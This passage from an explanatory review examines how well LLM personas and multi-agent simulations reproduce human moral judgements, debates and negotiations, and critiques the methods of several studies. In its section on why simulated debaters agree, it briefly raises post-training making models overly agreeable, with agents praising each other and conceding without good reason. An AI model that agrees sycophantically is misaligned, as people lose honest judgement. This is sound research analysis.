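| Fairness | −0.09 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| Loyalty | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Authority | −0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Purity | −0.16 | −0.07 | 0.01 |

Garzon-Vico and colleagues conclude that the personas reproduce the structure of human moral reasoning, but with less intensity. The correlations do not support this well, because nearly all of the personas' correlations are close to zero. The difference between personas and humans was statistically significant only for harm, but the lack of a significant difference elsewhere does not show that they matched. Random answers would also have been hard to distinguish from human ones on loyalty, where the human correlation is 0.04.

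The researchers suggest that the weak aversion to harm may be a realistic "CEO flavor", since executives often reason in a calculating way. But the human participants were not executives, so the study cannot show whether the weak aversion reflects a successful imitation of executives or a failure to imitate people in general.

The researchers ran each version of the test five times. When the personas used one score at a time, the estimated effect of concern about harm changed direction between runs. In the first run, personas that cared more about harm were more willing to sacrifice someone, which is the opposite of the human result. In the other four runs, the effect was negative or absent.

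## Personas debating moral dilemmas

Each ventilator panel met only once. Other researchers have run simulated moral debates hundreds of times, averaged the results, and found that personas often change their answers and frequently end up agreeing. It is much harder to tell why, since two personas that run on the same model may agree for reasons that have little to do with the arguments.

### How far a persona moves a moral answer

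A debate needs participants who disagree at the start. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) measured how much a persona changes a model's moral answers without any debate. They had 15 models play 100 characters and answer the 30 questions of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5. Each character answered every question ten times, at a temperature of 0.1.

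The researchers call the spread of answers between characters moral susceptibility. Measured as the standard deviation averaged over questions, it ranged from 0.66 points for GPT-4o Mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The spread between repeated answers from the same character varied far more between models, from about 0.01 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.3 for DeepSeek V3. Differences between characters were about 80 times as large as this random variation in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only about twice as large in DeepSeek V3. A changed answer after a debate is therefore much better evidence that the debate had an effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5 than in DeepSeek V3.

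Characters also disagreed less about fairness than about the questionnaire as a whole in all 15 models, and less about care in 13. Simulated debaters may therefore start out closer together on a question of harm or fairness than on one of authority or purity. Costa and colleagues compared models with one another, not with people, so their results can't show whether personas differ too little or too much.

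### Arguing over who is to blame

*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) used 131 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. All concern relationships, and human annotators had split evenly between blaming the poster and blaming the other people involved. Each persona combined an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality profile. The researchers drew 500 of the 10,800 possible combinations.

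Each persona first judged the dilemmas alone, from 1 (the author is strongly to blame) to 5 (the others are). With GPT-4o, every persona group averaged below 3, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a bias towards blaming the author. The bias is small, since GPT-4o without a persona averaged 2.86, and the human benchmark of 3 is unreliable because some dilemmas may have had only 12 votes. With 12 votes, a 6–6 tie is nearly as likely when the wider population splits 60–40 (18%) as when it splits evenly (23%). Another model, Qwen3, leaned slightly towards blaming the others, averaging 3.15.

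Political ideology and personality affected these judgements most. Libertarian-left personas blamed the author least and authoritarian-right personas most, while social class had no significant effect. As with the virtual executives, some of the results partly repeat the prompt. The description of a highly open person includes having liberal views. The agreeable personas emphasised care, and their description includes being sympathetic and compassionate.

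These personas judged the conflicts as impartial observers. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues told the models to answer as one of the parties. GPT-4o's average rose from 2.72 as an observer to 3.30 as the author, and fell to 1.82 as the author's opponent. Llama 4 Maverick's averages, in the same order, were 2.71, 3.83 and 2.28. Researchers simulating affected people therefore can't assume that an observer with the same demographic traits would give the same answers.

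For each dilemma, Liu and colleagues sampled ten pairs of personas that had reached different judgements. Each pair debated for up to five rounds, taking turns to give reasons and a new rating, and stopped early if their ratings converged. The researchers measured how often debates ended in consensus, how many turns that took, and how often a persona finished with the rating it had started with. They call this last measure the win rate, which is misleading because if one persona starts at 2, the other starts at 4 and neither moves, both count as winners even though neither persuaded the other.

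Libertarian-left and highly open personas reached consensus more often than others, and disagreeable personas less often. In one version of the paper, Liu and colleagues also report higher win rates for liberal and open personas, but in the conference proceedings abstract they mention only consensus. They also observe that personas with higher consensus rates tended to be easier to persuade, so a high rate may reflect a readiness to give way rather than skill in arguing.

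The models became much more confident during the debates. The typical probability they assigned to their chosen rating rose from about 76% at the start to 99% at the end, whether or not the persona had changed its mind. The prompt contained the whole debate so far, including the persona's earlier answers, so some of this confidence may come from repetition.

A language model also scored each contribution for appeals to emotion, credibility and logic. The table shows the average scores in the first and last turns for four groups of personas.

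| Personas | Emotion | Credibility | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian left | 3.22 → 3.03 | 2.58 → 2.38 | 3.32 → 3.23 |
| Authoritarian right | 2.84 → 2.56 | 2.64 → 2.57 | 3.42 → 3.41 |
| High agreeableness | 3.43 → 3.40 | 2.93 → 2.96 | 3.30 → 3.06 |
| Low agreeableness | 2.69 → 2.27 | 1.95 → 1.50 | 3.43 → 3.22 |

Emotional appeals generally fell the most, typically by 0.2 to 0.3 points. Liu and colleagues describe this as a shift towards more tempered argument. But appeals to logic did not increase, so the arguments mostly became weaker in every respect. Disagreeable personas, which had trouble reaching consensus, showed some of the largest falls, which suggests that the decline was not simply a result of personas conceding.

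Liu and colleagues point out that many of their results resemble findings from psychology, for example that older adults judge harmful outcomes more severely. But no people debated these dilemmas, so there is no human benchmark for how often the debates should end in agreement or who should give way.

### Groups that accept more harm

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) used no personas in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*. They had six models rate how acceptable an action was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), either alone or after a discussion between two or three copies of the same model. The copies talked for six rounds with the stated goal of reaching a consensus, then each gave a final rating in private. In the most important dilemmas, which the researchers call personal, someone directly harms one person to help several others, for example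 by pushing a person to their death to save five.

The paper prints in full one discussion between two copies of a model. In the dilemma, set in an occupied country, an enemy doctor who performs fatal experiments orders a parent to hand over one of two children within a day. If the parent refuses, the doctor will take both. The copies discuss whether it is acceptable to choose one child.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
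|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Private rating | 7 | 6 |

Agent 1 first weighed the life of the child who could be saved against the parent's complicity, and noted that the parent was acting under duress. Agent 2 agreed, added that the choice would traumatise the parent and the surviving child, and gave a slightly higher rating. In the second round, Agent 1 decided that it had underrated the complexity of the case in its initial score. Agent 2 then called the choice an act of "moral resilience" that expressed parental love. After that, the agents mostly repeated these points and complimented each other on them. Agent 2 raised its rating to 6 after adding that the parent might grow from the experience.

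Neither agent lowered its rating. Both treated the complexity of the case as a reason to find the choice more acceptable, although complexity could equally be a reason for doubt. The trauma that Agent 2 mentioned counts, if anything, against the choice. A rating of 6 is defensible, but little in the discussion explains a rise from 2.

The average shift was much smaller than in this example. Keshmirian and colleagues estimated it on a logarithmic scale, where an effect of β multiplies the odds of a rating above any given point by e^β. For personal dilemmas, β was 0.594 across all models, which multiplies the odds by 1.8. If a model alone gave a rating above 4 in 30% of cases, a group would do so in about 44%. Ratings did not change significantly for impersonal dilemmas, in which someone causes the harm indirectly, for instance by flipping a switch. The table applies each model's estimate to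 the same invented starting point of 30%.

| Model | β | Odds multiplied by | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 5.2 | 69% |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 3.4 | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 49% |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 1.8 | 43% |

Most of these estimates are larger than the estimate for all models together, probably because pooling models with different starting points dilutes an effect on this scale. GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in groups of three. The shift also depended on the type of dilemma. In a separate set of dilemmas about harm through inaction, GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 became less utilitarian in groups.

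Human groups also become more willing to accept harm to one person for the benefit of many. Keshmirian and colleagues cite an experiment by Rokosz and others in which people in groups cared more about consequences, but did not care less about moral rules or become less reluctant to act. The models' pooled results looked somewhat similar, but the individual models differed. GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a rule when the benefit was large. Llama 3.3 became more accepting of actions with good overall outcomes, but also of some with the worst outcomes, which looks more like general leniency than utilitarian reasoning.

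The evidence on causes is also inconsistent. The paper's text reports that groups showed more impartial concern for everyone's welfare, but in its results by model, this concern fell significantly for three models and rose significantly for none. In the same results, five of the six models became more willing to inflict direct harm. If these results are correct, greater impartiality cannot explain the shift.

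The human results used for comparison come from earlier publications. Keshmirian and colleagues recruited 112 people only to check whether the models' arguments fitted their ratings. No human groups discussed the same dilemmas under the same instructions, so the study cannot establish whether the models' shift is larger or smaller than people's.

### Drift towards the model's own view

An earlier study, *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024), found a different kind of movement. In it, 40 Republican and 40 Democratic personas debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Some debates included a "default" agent, told only that it was an American, whose answers were used to measure the model's own leaning. Throughout each debate, the agents rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10, without seeing one another's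 ratings or their own earlier ones.

The default agent barely changed its views during the debates, while the Republican and Democratic personas moved towards its position. On three of the four topics, the default agent leaned towards the Democratic view, and the Republican personas shifted much more than the Democratic ones. Removing the default agent from the debate did not stop the shift. Personas from both parties also became more moderate when they talked only to members of their own party.

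Taubenfeld and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Hobolt and others, who put Labour and Conservative supporters in England into discussion groups and found that groups of like-minded people became more polarised. The simulated groups moved in the opposite direction, but the experiment is not a close human benchmark because the country, topics and format were different.

The researchers then changed the model's political leaning without changing the personas. They had a partisan persona answer 100 political questions 20 times each, and fine-tuned an open model, Mistral 7B, on the 2,000 answers. One of the milder versions of Republican fine-tuning lowered the default agent's final rating on racism from 8.4 to 5.1, and reduced the model's score on a general knowledge test by less than two points. When the original personas debated again on fine-tuned models, their positions shifted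 in the same direction as the default agent's. This is strong evidence that the underlying model influences the outcome of a debate. The models date from 2023, so the drift may be larger or smaller in current ones.

### Why simulated debaters agree

Personas in these debates may agree for at least three reasons. One persona may have persuaded the other. Both may have drifted towards the leaning of the model they share. Or post-training, which rewards responses that human raters like, may have made the model too likely to agree with the other speaker.

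These explanations sometimes predict different outcomes. Suppose a Republican persona rates the seriousness of climate change at 2, a Democratic persona rates it at 10, and the model without a persona rates it at 8. Two equally agreeable debaters would meet near 6, whereas a shared leaning would pull both towards 8. If persuasion were responsible, better arguments for the Republican side would lower the final ratings.

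The results of Taubenfeld and colleagues fit best with the idea that the personas share the underlying model's leaning. Agreeableness alone does not explain why two simulated Republicans who already agree both become more moderate. But a model's leaning does not fully determine the outcome either. In the study by Keshmirian and colleagues, the copies of a model had no personas, but they still moved away from the answers the same model gave on its own.

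Agreeableness could have contributed to that shift, since the agents complimented each other in the printed discussion. One text classifier labelled 12% of the arguments written alone as approving and 33% of those written in groups, although some of this approval was probably for the other speaker rather than the action. The instructions also encouraged agreement. Keshmirian and colleagues told the agents to seek a consensus. Liu and colleagues first told each persona to keep its judgement consistent with who it was, but during the debate told it that intellectual honesty mattered more than consistency.

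The table lists comparisons that would help separate the explanations, and which of the three debate studies made them.

| Comparison | What it would reveal | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the personas but change the model | Whether the model's leaning affects the outcome | Taubenfeld and colleagues, by fine-tuning; Liu and colleagues, by using several models |
| Let personas who already agree talk to each other | Whether they drift without an opponent to please | Taubenfeld and colleagues |
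| Collect ratings in private | Whether agents agree only in front of others | Keshmirian and colleagues; Taubenfeld and colleagues |
| Let one agent reconsider alone for the same number of rounds | Whether the change requires a discussion | None |
| Replace the opponent's reasons with a bare statement of its position | Whether the reasons matter | None |
| Run the debate on the same model before and after post-training | Whether post-training makes agents more agreeable | None |

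Varying the model is the most common of these tests. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) varies it in debates between neutral, Democratic and Republican agents. Liu and colleagues found broadly similar patterns across models, except that Qwen3 blamed the other party more often. Similar results across models could still have a shared cause, because different developers train on much of the same text and use similar post-training.

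The lack of a comparison with a lone model that writes as much as a group member matters most for the study by Keshmirian and colleagues. A model working alone gave one answer, while each member of a group wrote six contributions before its final rating. The shift might therefore come from thinking for longer, or from rereading arguments that all support the same side. The simulated deliberative poll discussed later addresses this problem with a sealed-monologue test.

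The private ratings are less informative than they would be with people. Someone who agrees in a meeting to be polite can still remember what they believed beforehand. The model's private answer depends on a prompt that contains the whole discussion, so the pressure to agree may continue after the other agent has gone. A researcher could reduce this pressure by removing the other agent's praise and ratings from the transcript and leaving only the arguments.

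The most direct test of persuasion would be to replace the reasons an opponent gives, and it would be easy to run. If a persona shifts just as far when its opponent merely repeats "I think the author is to blame", the arguments did not change its answer. If it shifts only in response to good arguments, persuasion becomes a much more plausible explanation of the simulation's results.

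## Simulated negotiations

Simulated negotiations can go wrong by ending without a deal, whereas simulated moral debates often end in agreement whether or not the arguments justify it. In *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026), groups of language-model agents bargained over a regulation. When the agents kept no structured notes, 314 of 315 runs ended without a deal.

Whether that is a failure depends on what the agents are for. Andric calls a model a solver when it is meant to find the best move, and a sampler when it is meant to behave as varied people plausibly would. People hesitate, concede late, settle for mediocre terms and sometimes fail to agree. A company that wants software to negotiate its contracts needs a solver, while a researcher who wants to know how talks between banks and a regulator might end needs a sampler. The sampler's outcomes should have distributional fidelity,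 meaning that over many runs they vary in the same way as the outcomes of human negotiations.

### Fifteen turns to agree on a rule

Andric based the simulation on negotiated rulemaking, an American procedure in which a government agency invites the affected parties to work out the text of a rule. The simulation has three settings. In the first, a Capital Markets Authority, a large bank, an investment bank, a trade association and a public interest group discuss limits on banks' trading. The second is the same except that the industry presents a united front. In the third, an electricity authority, manufacturers, data-centre and telecom operators, utilities and a coalition for essential services negotiate who loses power first in an emergency.

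One agent acts on each turn and a run lasts at most 15 turns, so each of the five agents acts about three times. Before acting, the agent receives a description of the situation, the last five turns and a private brief with its ranked objectives and red lines. The large bank, for instance, is defending about $5 billion in revenue. The agent then chooses one of five actions (support, oppose, concede, counter or exit) and gives a short public reason.

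A fixed rule classifies the ending from the last ten turns. It checks these conditions in order:

| Ending | Condition |
|---|---|
| Breakdown | Any agent exits |
| Consensus | At least 80% of actions are "support" or "concede", and so is every action in the latest full round |
| Compromise | At least 30% of actions are "concede", from at least two agents |
| Authority decides | None of the above |

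The rule is reproducible but crude, because it depends on the names of the actions, not the terms. Three concessions and seven counters count as a compromise when two agents made the concessions, even if they never accepted the same text. Two concessions, five expressions of support and three counters count as a failure. Andric tried nine combinations of the thresholds, and none changed the conclusions.

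### Varied moves, identical endings

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 played without notes, and only one of their 180 runs ended in agreement. Andric then switched on the reasoning mode of the three models that have one, which lets a model work through a problem privately before it answers. None of the 135 runs in this mode ended in agreement. When Andric later gave DeepSeek more room to reason, 2 of its 45 runs ended in agreement.

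Reasoning did change how some agents behaved. In the electricity setting, DeepSeek's agents backed parts of one another's proposals and offered exemptions. In 14 of 15 runs, at least one agent moved from opposing or countering to supporting or conceding, and no two runs followed the same sequence of actions. Andric read the closing turns of all 15 runs and found that in every run at least one agent was still rejecting another party's central demand, most often the utilities' demand to recover their costs. GPT-5.2's agents, by contrast, chose "counter" on every turn of every run in all three settings.

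Andric measures the variety of moves with normalised entropy. If pᵢ is the share of turns on which agents chose action i, then

normalised entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ 5

Suppose the shares of the five actions are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. An action that never occurs contributes nothing, so the sum is

0.529 + 0.521 + 0.464 + 0.332 = 1.846

Dividing by log₂ 5 (2.322) gives about 0.80. The score is 0 when agents repeat one action throughout and 1 when they use all five equally often.

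| Agents | Setting | Entropy of moves | Agreements in 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Electricity | 0.00 | 0 |
| DeepSeek with reasoning | Electricity | 0.54 | 0 |
| DeepSeek with notes | Electricity | 0.63 | 14 |
| Gemini with notes | Divided industry | 0.43 | 15 |
| Hand-coded agents that concede near the deadline | Divided industry | 0.39 | 14 |

DeepSeek's reasoning agents made more varied moves than two of the groups that nearly always agreed. A researcher who checked only whether the transcripts looked lively and different from one another would have approved those agents' transcripts. The same formula can measure the variety of endings, with three possible endings in place of five actions. Fifteen identical endings score 0, while the 12 compromises, 2 consensuses and 1 failure of DeepSeek's note-writing agents score 0.57. Researchers who use a simulation to show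 how negotiations might end need to measure the variety of endings at least as much as the variety of moves.

### What led agents to agree

The short private notes that made the difference had five fields, which each agent updated before every action: its own concessions, the other parties' concessions, the current state of the talks, its assessment of its opponents and the issues still open. With these notes, 141 of 180 runs ended in agreement. The rate ranged from 43 of 45 runs for Gemini to 25 of 45 for GPT-5.2.

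Andric ran further tests to find out why, mostly on Gemini. Agents never reached agreement when they had the same amount of space to write but no notes, when they had other kinds of notebook, or when they were simply told to think in private. The notes worked just as well without the word "concession" in their fields. Andric also gave agents a ready-made summary of how far each party had softened and how many turns remained. These agents made a counteroffer on every turn, and Andric concludes that an agent has to write the notes itself.

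That last test is less conclusive than it looks. Agents without notes rarely soften their positions, so they would mostly have read in the summary that nobody was conceding, which is a reason to stand firm. The summary also left out the open issues. A better test of whether the writing itself matters would be to give agents a full set of notes that a different agent wrote in a successful run.

Andric also programmed agents with simple bargaining strategies, using no language model, and had them play the divided-industry setting under the same rules.

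| Strategy | Agreements in 15 runs |
|---|---|
| Concede more often as the deadline approaches | 14 |
| The same, with 10% random actions | 13 |
| A mixture of strategies | 13 |
| Support once the others have softened enough | 7 |
| Concede only after someone else has | 0 |
| Always counter | 0 |

In the first strategy, the chance of conceding on turn t of 15 is (t/15)^β, where β differs between agents. With β = 1, the chance is 20% on turn 3 and 80% on turn 12. The reasoning models failed in ways that resemble the two strategies that always failed. GPT-5.2 behaved like the agents that always counter. DeepSeek behaved more like the agents that wait for someone else to concede. Those agents softened in two thirds of their runs but never closed a deal.

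### When is an ending implausible?

Fifteen failures in fifteen runs do not show that failure is certain. Andric uses a Wilson bound, a standard way of estimating a range for a percentage from a small sample. When all n runs end the same way, the lower end of the 95% range is

n / (n + 1.96²) = 15 / 18.84 ≈ 0.80

The true failure rate for that model and setting is therefore probably at least 80%. If it were exactly 80%, fifteen failures in a row would happen only about 3.5% of the time (0.8¹⁵). Pooling all 135 reasoning runs raises the bound to 97%, but this assumes that three models in three settings share one failure rate.

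Andric considers near-universal failure and near-universal compromise both implausible, because no documented kind of multi-party bargaining always ends the same way. Gemini's note-writing agents compromised in 42 of 45 runs, which puts the lower bound on their compromise rate at 0.82. These runs show that the rules permit agreement, but Andric does not regard the agents as realistic negotiators or recommend the notes as a remedy. GPT-5.2's note-writing agents produced a more even mixture of outcomes, but a mixture can also be inaccurate. If real groups would fail three quarters of the time, a simulation that fails half the time is no more accurate than one that always fails.

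Andric compares the simulations with human figures from other kinds of bargaining. In ultimatum games, where one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or reject, people reject about 16% of offers. Rejection leaves both players with nothing, whereas in Andric's settings the authority steps in when talks fail. Andric accepts that this difference could make failure more common and therefore rules out only endings that occur in nearly every negotiation.

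Negotiated rulemaking is a closer match, but its failure rate is about two thirds or one fifth, depending on how failure is defined. Andric cites research in which about a third of proceedings reached full consensus. Government Executive's *Study: Consensus rulemaking not working* (1998) reports a count by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, in which agencies abandoned 13 of 67 negotiated rulemakings before any consensus. Real committees that fall short of full consensus may also report partial agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking*.

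Human negotiations also last far longer than 15 turns. Those at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took an average of 2.8 years, according to Government Executive. Even successful negotiations did not always settle the dispute. Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, found that 6 of the EPA's 12 negotiated rules led to court challenges. These figures cast doubt on a simulation that fails every time, but researchers cannot use them to determine the right failure rate.

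### Was holding out rational?

An agent that refuses to settle may be using a good strategy. In Andric's settings, failure carries no penalty, and the prompt includes a reminder to every agent that the authority will decide open issues "based on positions taken", which gives agents a reason to keep stating a strong position until the end. The authority, itself one of the five agents, has even less reason to compromise because it gets to decide if the talks fail.

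Andric gives three replies. Hand-coded agents with ordinary bargaining strategies usually agreed under the same deadline. Agents that had decided to hold out should have produced flat, repetitive transcripts, but DeepSeek's agents explored options and softened their positions. The same models also usually agreed under that deadline once they kept notes.

The first two replies are limited. The hand-coded agents conceded because Andric programmed them to, and the settings have no payoffs that would show whether conceding served their interests. An agent that intends to hold out can also make friendly gestures, since it gives up nothing by making them. The third reply is stronger because, if the deadline made refusal the only sensible choice, five short notes should not have produced agreement in most runs, unless they led agents to concede against their own interests. Without payoffs, we can't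 rule that out.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), by contrast, nine models bargained over supply contracts and agreed in 98.9% of 9,840 negotiations. The buyer and seller both gained by trading, and delay reduced the value of a deal. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which feature matters most, but together they suggest that the set-up strongly affects whether agents agree. Andric could test the objection more directly by making failure to agree leave everyone worse off. Giving the same briefs to human groups would show whether people hold out too, a comparison Andric acknowledges the study lacks.

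### Similar gains from different bargaining

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, tested people and language models on the same bargaining game. They had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had private values for the other colours. If a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another, both gain if the first player trades it to the second for a green one. Groups of language-model agents then replayed the games from the same starting positions.

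In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain and the best models achieved 62%. People tended to offer about as many chips as they requested, and other players often refused. GPT-4o made more generous offers, including some that would leave it worse off, and the other GPT-4o agents usually accepted.

The totals here were similar even though the moves differed, so a researcher who checked only the outcome would have been misled. Andric's study had the opposite problem, since varied moves hid identical endings. The totals might not stay similar if the agents played against people, who could take advantage of their generosity. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may bargain differently.

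### Personality in an online dispute

Researchers often give simulated negotiators a personality as well as interests. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether personality affects the behaviour of such agents the way it affects people's. The human benchmark was 248 role-played disputes between people who had taken a Big Five personality test.

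In the dispute, a buyer who ordered a basketball jersey online for a sick nephew says the seller sent the wrong one. The seller replies that the listing named no player and that all sales are final. They negotiate over five issues: a refund, the removal of each side's negative review, and an apology from each side. Each participant values the issues differently. A seller who assigns 40 points to the removal of the buyer's review and 15 to the buyer's apology scores 55 if those are the only two issues they win.

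The researchers simulated the dispute 500 times with GPT-4o mini and 250 times each with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They drew personality profiles from the range found among the human participants and described each with 15 adjectives, adding "very" for a strong trait and "a bit" for a weak one. The study therefore compares how traits relate to behaviour in humans and agents, and does not treat the agents as digital twins of particular people.

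Kwon and colleagues recorded each side's score, whether it accepted an offer and whether it walked away. A language model also sorted the statements into types. Cooperative statements include proposals, concessions and explanations of what someone needs, and competitive ones include threats and appeals to rules. The table shows how often speakers responded in particular ways.

| Response | People | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o mini |
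|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative reply to a cooperative turn | 69% | 90% | 74% | 89% |
| Competitive reply to a competitive turn | 35% | 13% | 26% | 49% |
| Competitive reply to a non-competitive turn | 23% | 11% | 17% | 42% |
| Non-competitive reply to a competitive turn | 89% | 98% | 69% | 86% |

(The second and fourth rows can add up to more than 100%, presumably because one turn can contain both kinds of statement.) No model was closest to people on every measure. GPT-4o mini escalated the dispute almost twice as often as people did, and Claude about half as often. People usually established what had happened before making proposals, whereas most of the models started with proposals and conceded earlier. Facts made up about 22% of people's statements and 20% of Claude's, but 2% to 3% of the other two models'.

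Personality also affected agents and people differently. More agreeable agents scored lower with all three models, but no trait significantly predicted people's scores. People high in neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions) were less likely to accept an offer, and their partners were more likely to accept one. None of the models reproduced this pattern. An agent told that it is very agreeable may follow that description in almost everything it does, much as survey personas rely too heavily on a few attributes.

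The evidence on personality is weaker than the evidence in the table of responses, because Kwon and colleagues mainly compare which effects were statistically significant. Significance depends on the amount and noisiness of the data as well as the size of the effect. In their analysis of how often speakers returned cooperation, an estimate of 4.02 for openness among people was barely significant, while an estimate of 1.10 for agreeableness in GPT-4o mini was easily significant. Some human effects may therefore have gone undetected. A direct test of whether the human and simulated estimates differed would have been better.

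An agent's role affected its score more than its personality did. With personality held constant, the estimates imply that GPT-4o mini's sellers scored about 34 points more than its buyers, while Claude's sellers scored about 24 points fewer. Human sellers scored about 6 points fewer than human buyers. A researcher using these agents to study who usually wins such disputes would reach opposite conclusions depending on the model.

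*Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) proposes setting an agent's warmth and dominance to chosen levels and measuring how each combination performs. Researchers have struggled to test whether being both very warm and very dominant works best, because people find it difficult to stay that way, especially with a hostile opponent. An agent that keeps its assigned manner under pressure could be useful for such experiments, even though it would not represent typical people well.

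Vaccaro and Curhan caution that an agent's warm language may not reflect anything like a human disposition and that results may depend on the model. They recommend checking large simulated experiments against smaller ones with people. Care is needed even when comparing simulations with each other. In a competition they cite, with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, warmer agents did better on every main measure, but the agreeable agents in the jersey dispute got lower scores.

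### When identity competes with payoffs

The jersey study varied personality. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) instead tested what happens when agents are given social roles but the payoffs stay fixed. Four agents play an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen, and each makes one choice without seeing the others'. The industrialist can pollute or produce cleanly, the government can regulate or not, the activist can campaign or not, and the citizen can buy cheap or green products.

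The payoffs favour the polluting outcome in 12 of the 53 scenarios and the green outcome in the other 41. In one of the 12, a debt crisis, the industrialist's payoff is between 9.5 and 15 for polluting and between −0.5 and 3 for producing cleanly, so polluting has the higher payoff whatever the others do. The researchers checked whether the four agents' choices formed a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own choice.

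The experiments varied whether agents had a persona and whether they saw the payoffs. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B, the largest of the four open models tested, reached an equilibrium.

| Persona | Payoffs | Equilibrium when polluting pays | Equilibrium when going green pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Hidden | 0% | 89% |
| Yes | Shown | 0% | 75% |
| No | Hidden | 0% | 96% |
| No | Shown | 90% | 17% |

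When polluting had the higher payoff, Qwen2.5-32B reached an equilibrium only if the agents had no persona and could see the payoffs. A smaller Qwen model showed a similar pattern, reaching an equilibrium in 65% of runs in that condition. Llama and Mistral models never reached one in these scenarios. In the same scenarios with payoffs hidden, adding personas raised the share of runs in which all four agents made the green choice from 27% to 45% for Llama and from 22% to 58% for Mistral.

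Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that a persona can override incentives, and that choosing one is therefore a decision about the simulation's result. But their design does not fully isolate the persona. Agents without a persona were also told to choose "based on the payoff information provided", an instruction the standard personas did not include. The jump from 0% to 90% could come from removing the identity, adding the instruction or both. The researchers also wrote a version of the personas that tells agents to put payoffs first, but in their main results on wording they report only how many different outcomes seven versions produced, an average of just over two per scenario. Comparing equilibrium rates with and without that instruction for the same personas would help separate the two explanations.

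The equilibrium rate can also exaggerate how much agents ignore their payoffs, because the group misses the equilibrium if even one of the four agents deviates. If each agent independently followed its payoffs 80% of the time, all four would do so in only 41% of runs (0.8⁴). If the activist always campaigned, the group would miss the polluting equilibrium even if an industrialist polluted every time, so a rate of 0% does not mean that every agent chose to protect the environment.

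Removing the persona did not make Qwen2.5-32B a reliable solver either. An agent that reasoned correctly from the payoffs should have done well in both kinds of scenario, but the model's success rate fell to 17% when going green was in its interest. Its choices may have followed a stereotype of selfish play rather than a calculation of the best option, or it may not have predicted that the other agents would cooperate.

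Equilibrium play is what a solver would choose given the payoffs, and real stakeholders may choose differently. A real activist might campaign at a loss, and a real industrialist might give up some profit to avoid a scandal, a risk mentioned in the industrialist's persona. If the payoff table omits such motives, agents that follow it perfectly will still predict people badly. The study shows that the persona changes the outcome, but because no people played these games, it doesn't show whether the persona brings the outcome closer to what real stakeholders would do.

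## A simulated deliberative poll beside a real one

Most simulated debates and negotiations have no human counterpart that went through the same procedure. A deliberative poll can provide one. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why deliberative polling?*, James Fishkin, the Stanford political scientist who devised the method, explains that ordinary polls mostly record impressions of headlines, because one voter among millions has little reason to study an issue. A deliberative poll instead estimates what the public would think if it could consider the issue under good conditions. Organisers survey a random sample and give its members balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issue in small groups, question competing experts and then answer the survey again. Fishkin also recommends interviewing a control group, whose answers can show how far opinion moved without deliberation.

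These events are expensive, so policymakers might like to simulate one first. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, set two conditions for doing so. (This is a different team from the Jang, Kim and Lee who tested GPT-4o's personas.) First, the personas' opinions must vary across demographic groups as the population's do, or the simulation starts with an unrepresentative public. Second, the personas must respond to one another, so that the exchange affects what they conclude. Otherwise, they may change their minds during a debate without the debate having caused it.

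### Personas that agree too much

To test the first condition, Jang and colleagues took 640 Korean personas from a public collection, four for every combination of sex, age group, education and region. Each persona had demographic facts and a written life story. The personas answered eight policy questions from two national surveys, one on the environment and one on the low birth rate. Each question offered two positions. The table shows the percentage choosing the first when GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, played the personas.

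| Policy choice | People | Full persona | Demographic facts only | No persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment over economic growth | 68 | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| Law enforcement over voluntary efforts | 54 | 43 | 38 | 18 |
| Climate adaptation over energy transition | 70 | 97 | 89 | 1 |
| Renewable energy over recycling technology | 51 | 12 | 76 | 100 |
| Flexible work over higher parental-leave pay | 61 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
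| More childcare over a better curriculum | 58 | 79 | 90 | 100 |
| Tax benefits over cash for families | 56 | 11 | 15 | 0 |
| Easier home loans over reserved housing | 53 | 98 | 97 | 49 |
| Average distance from people | – | 31 | 30 | 41 |

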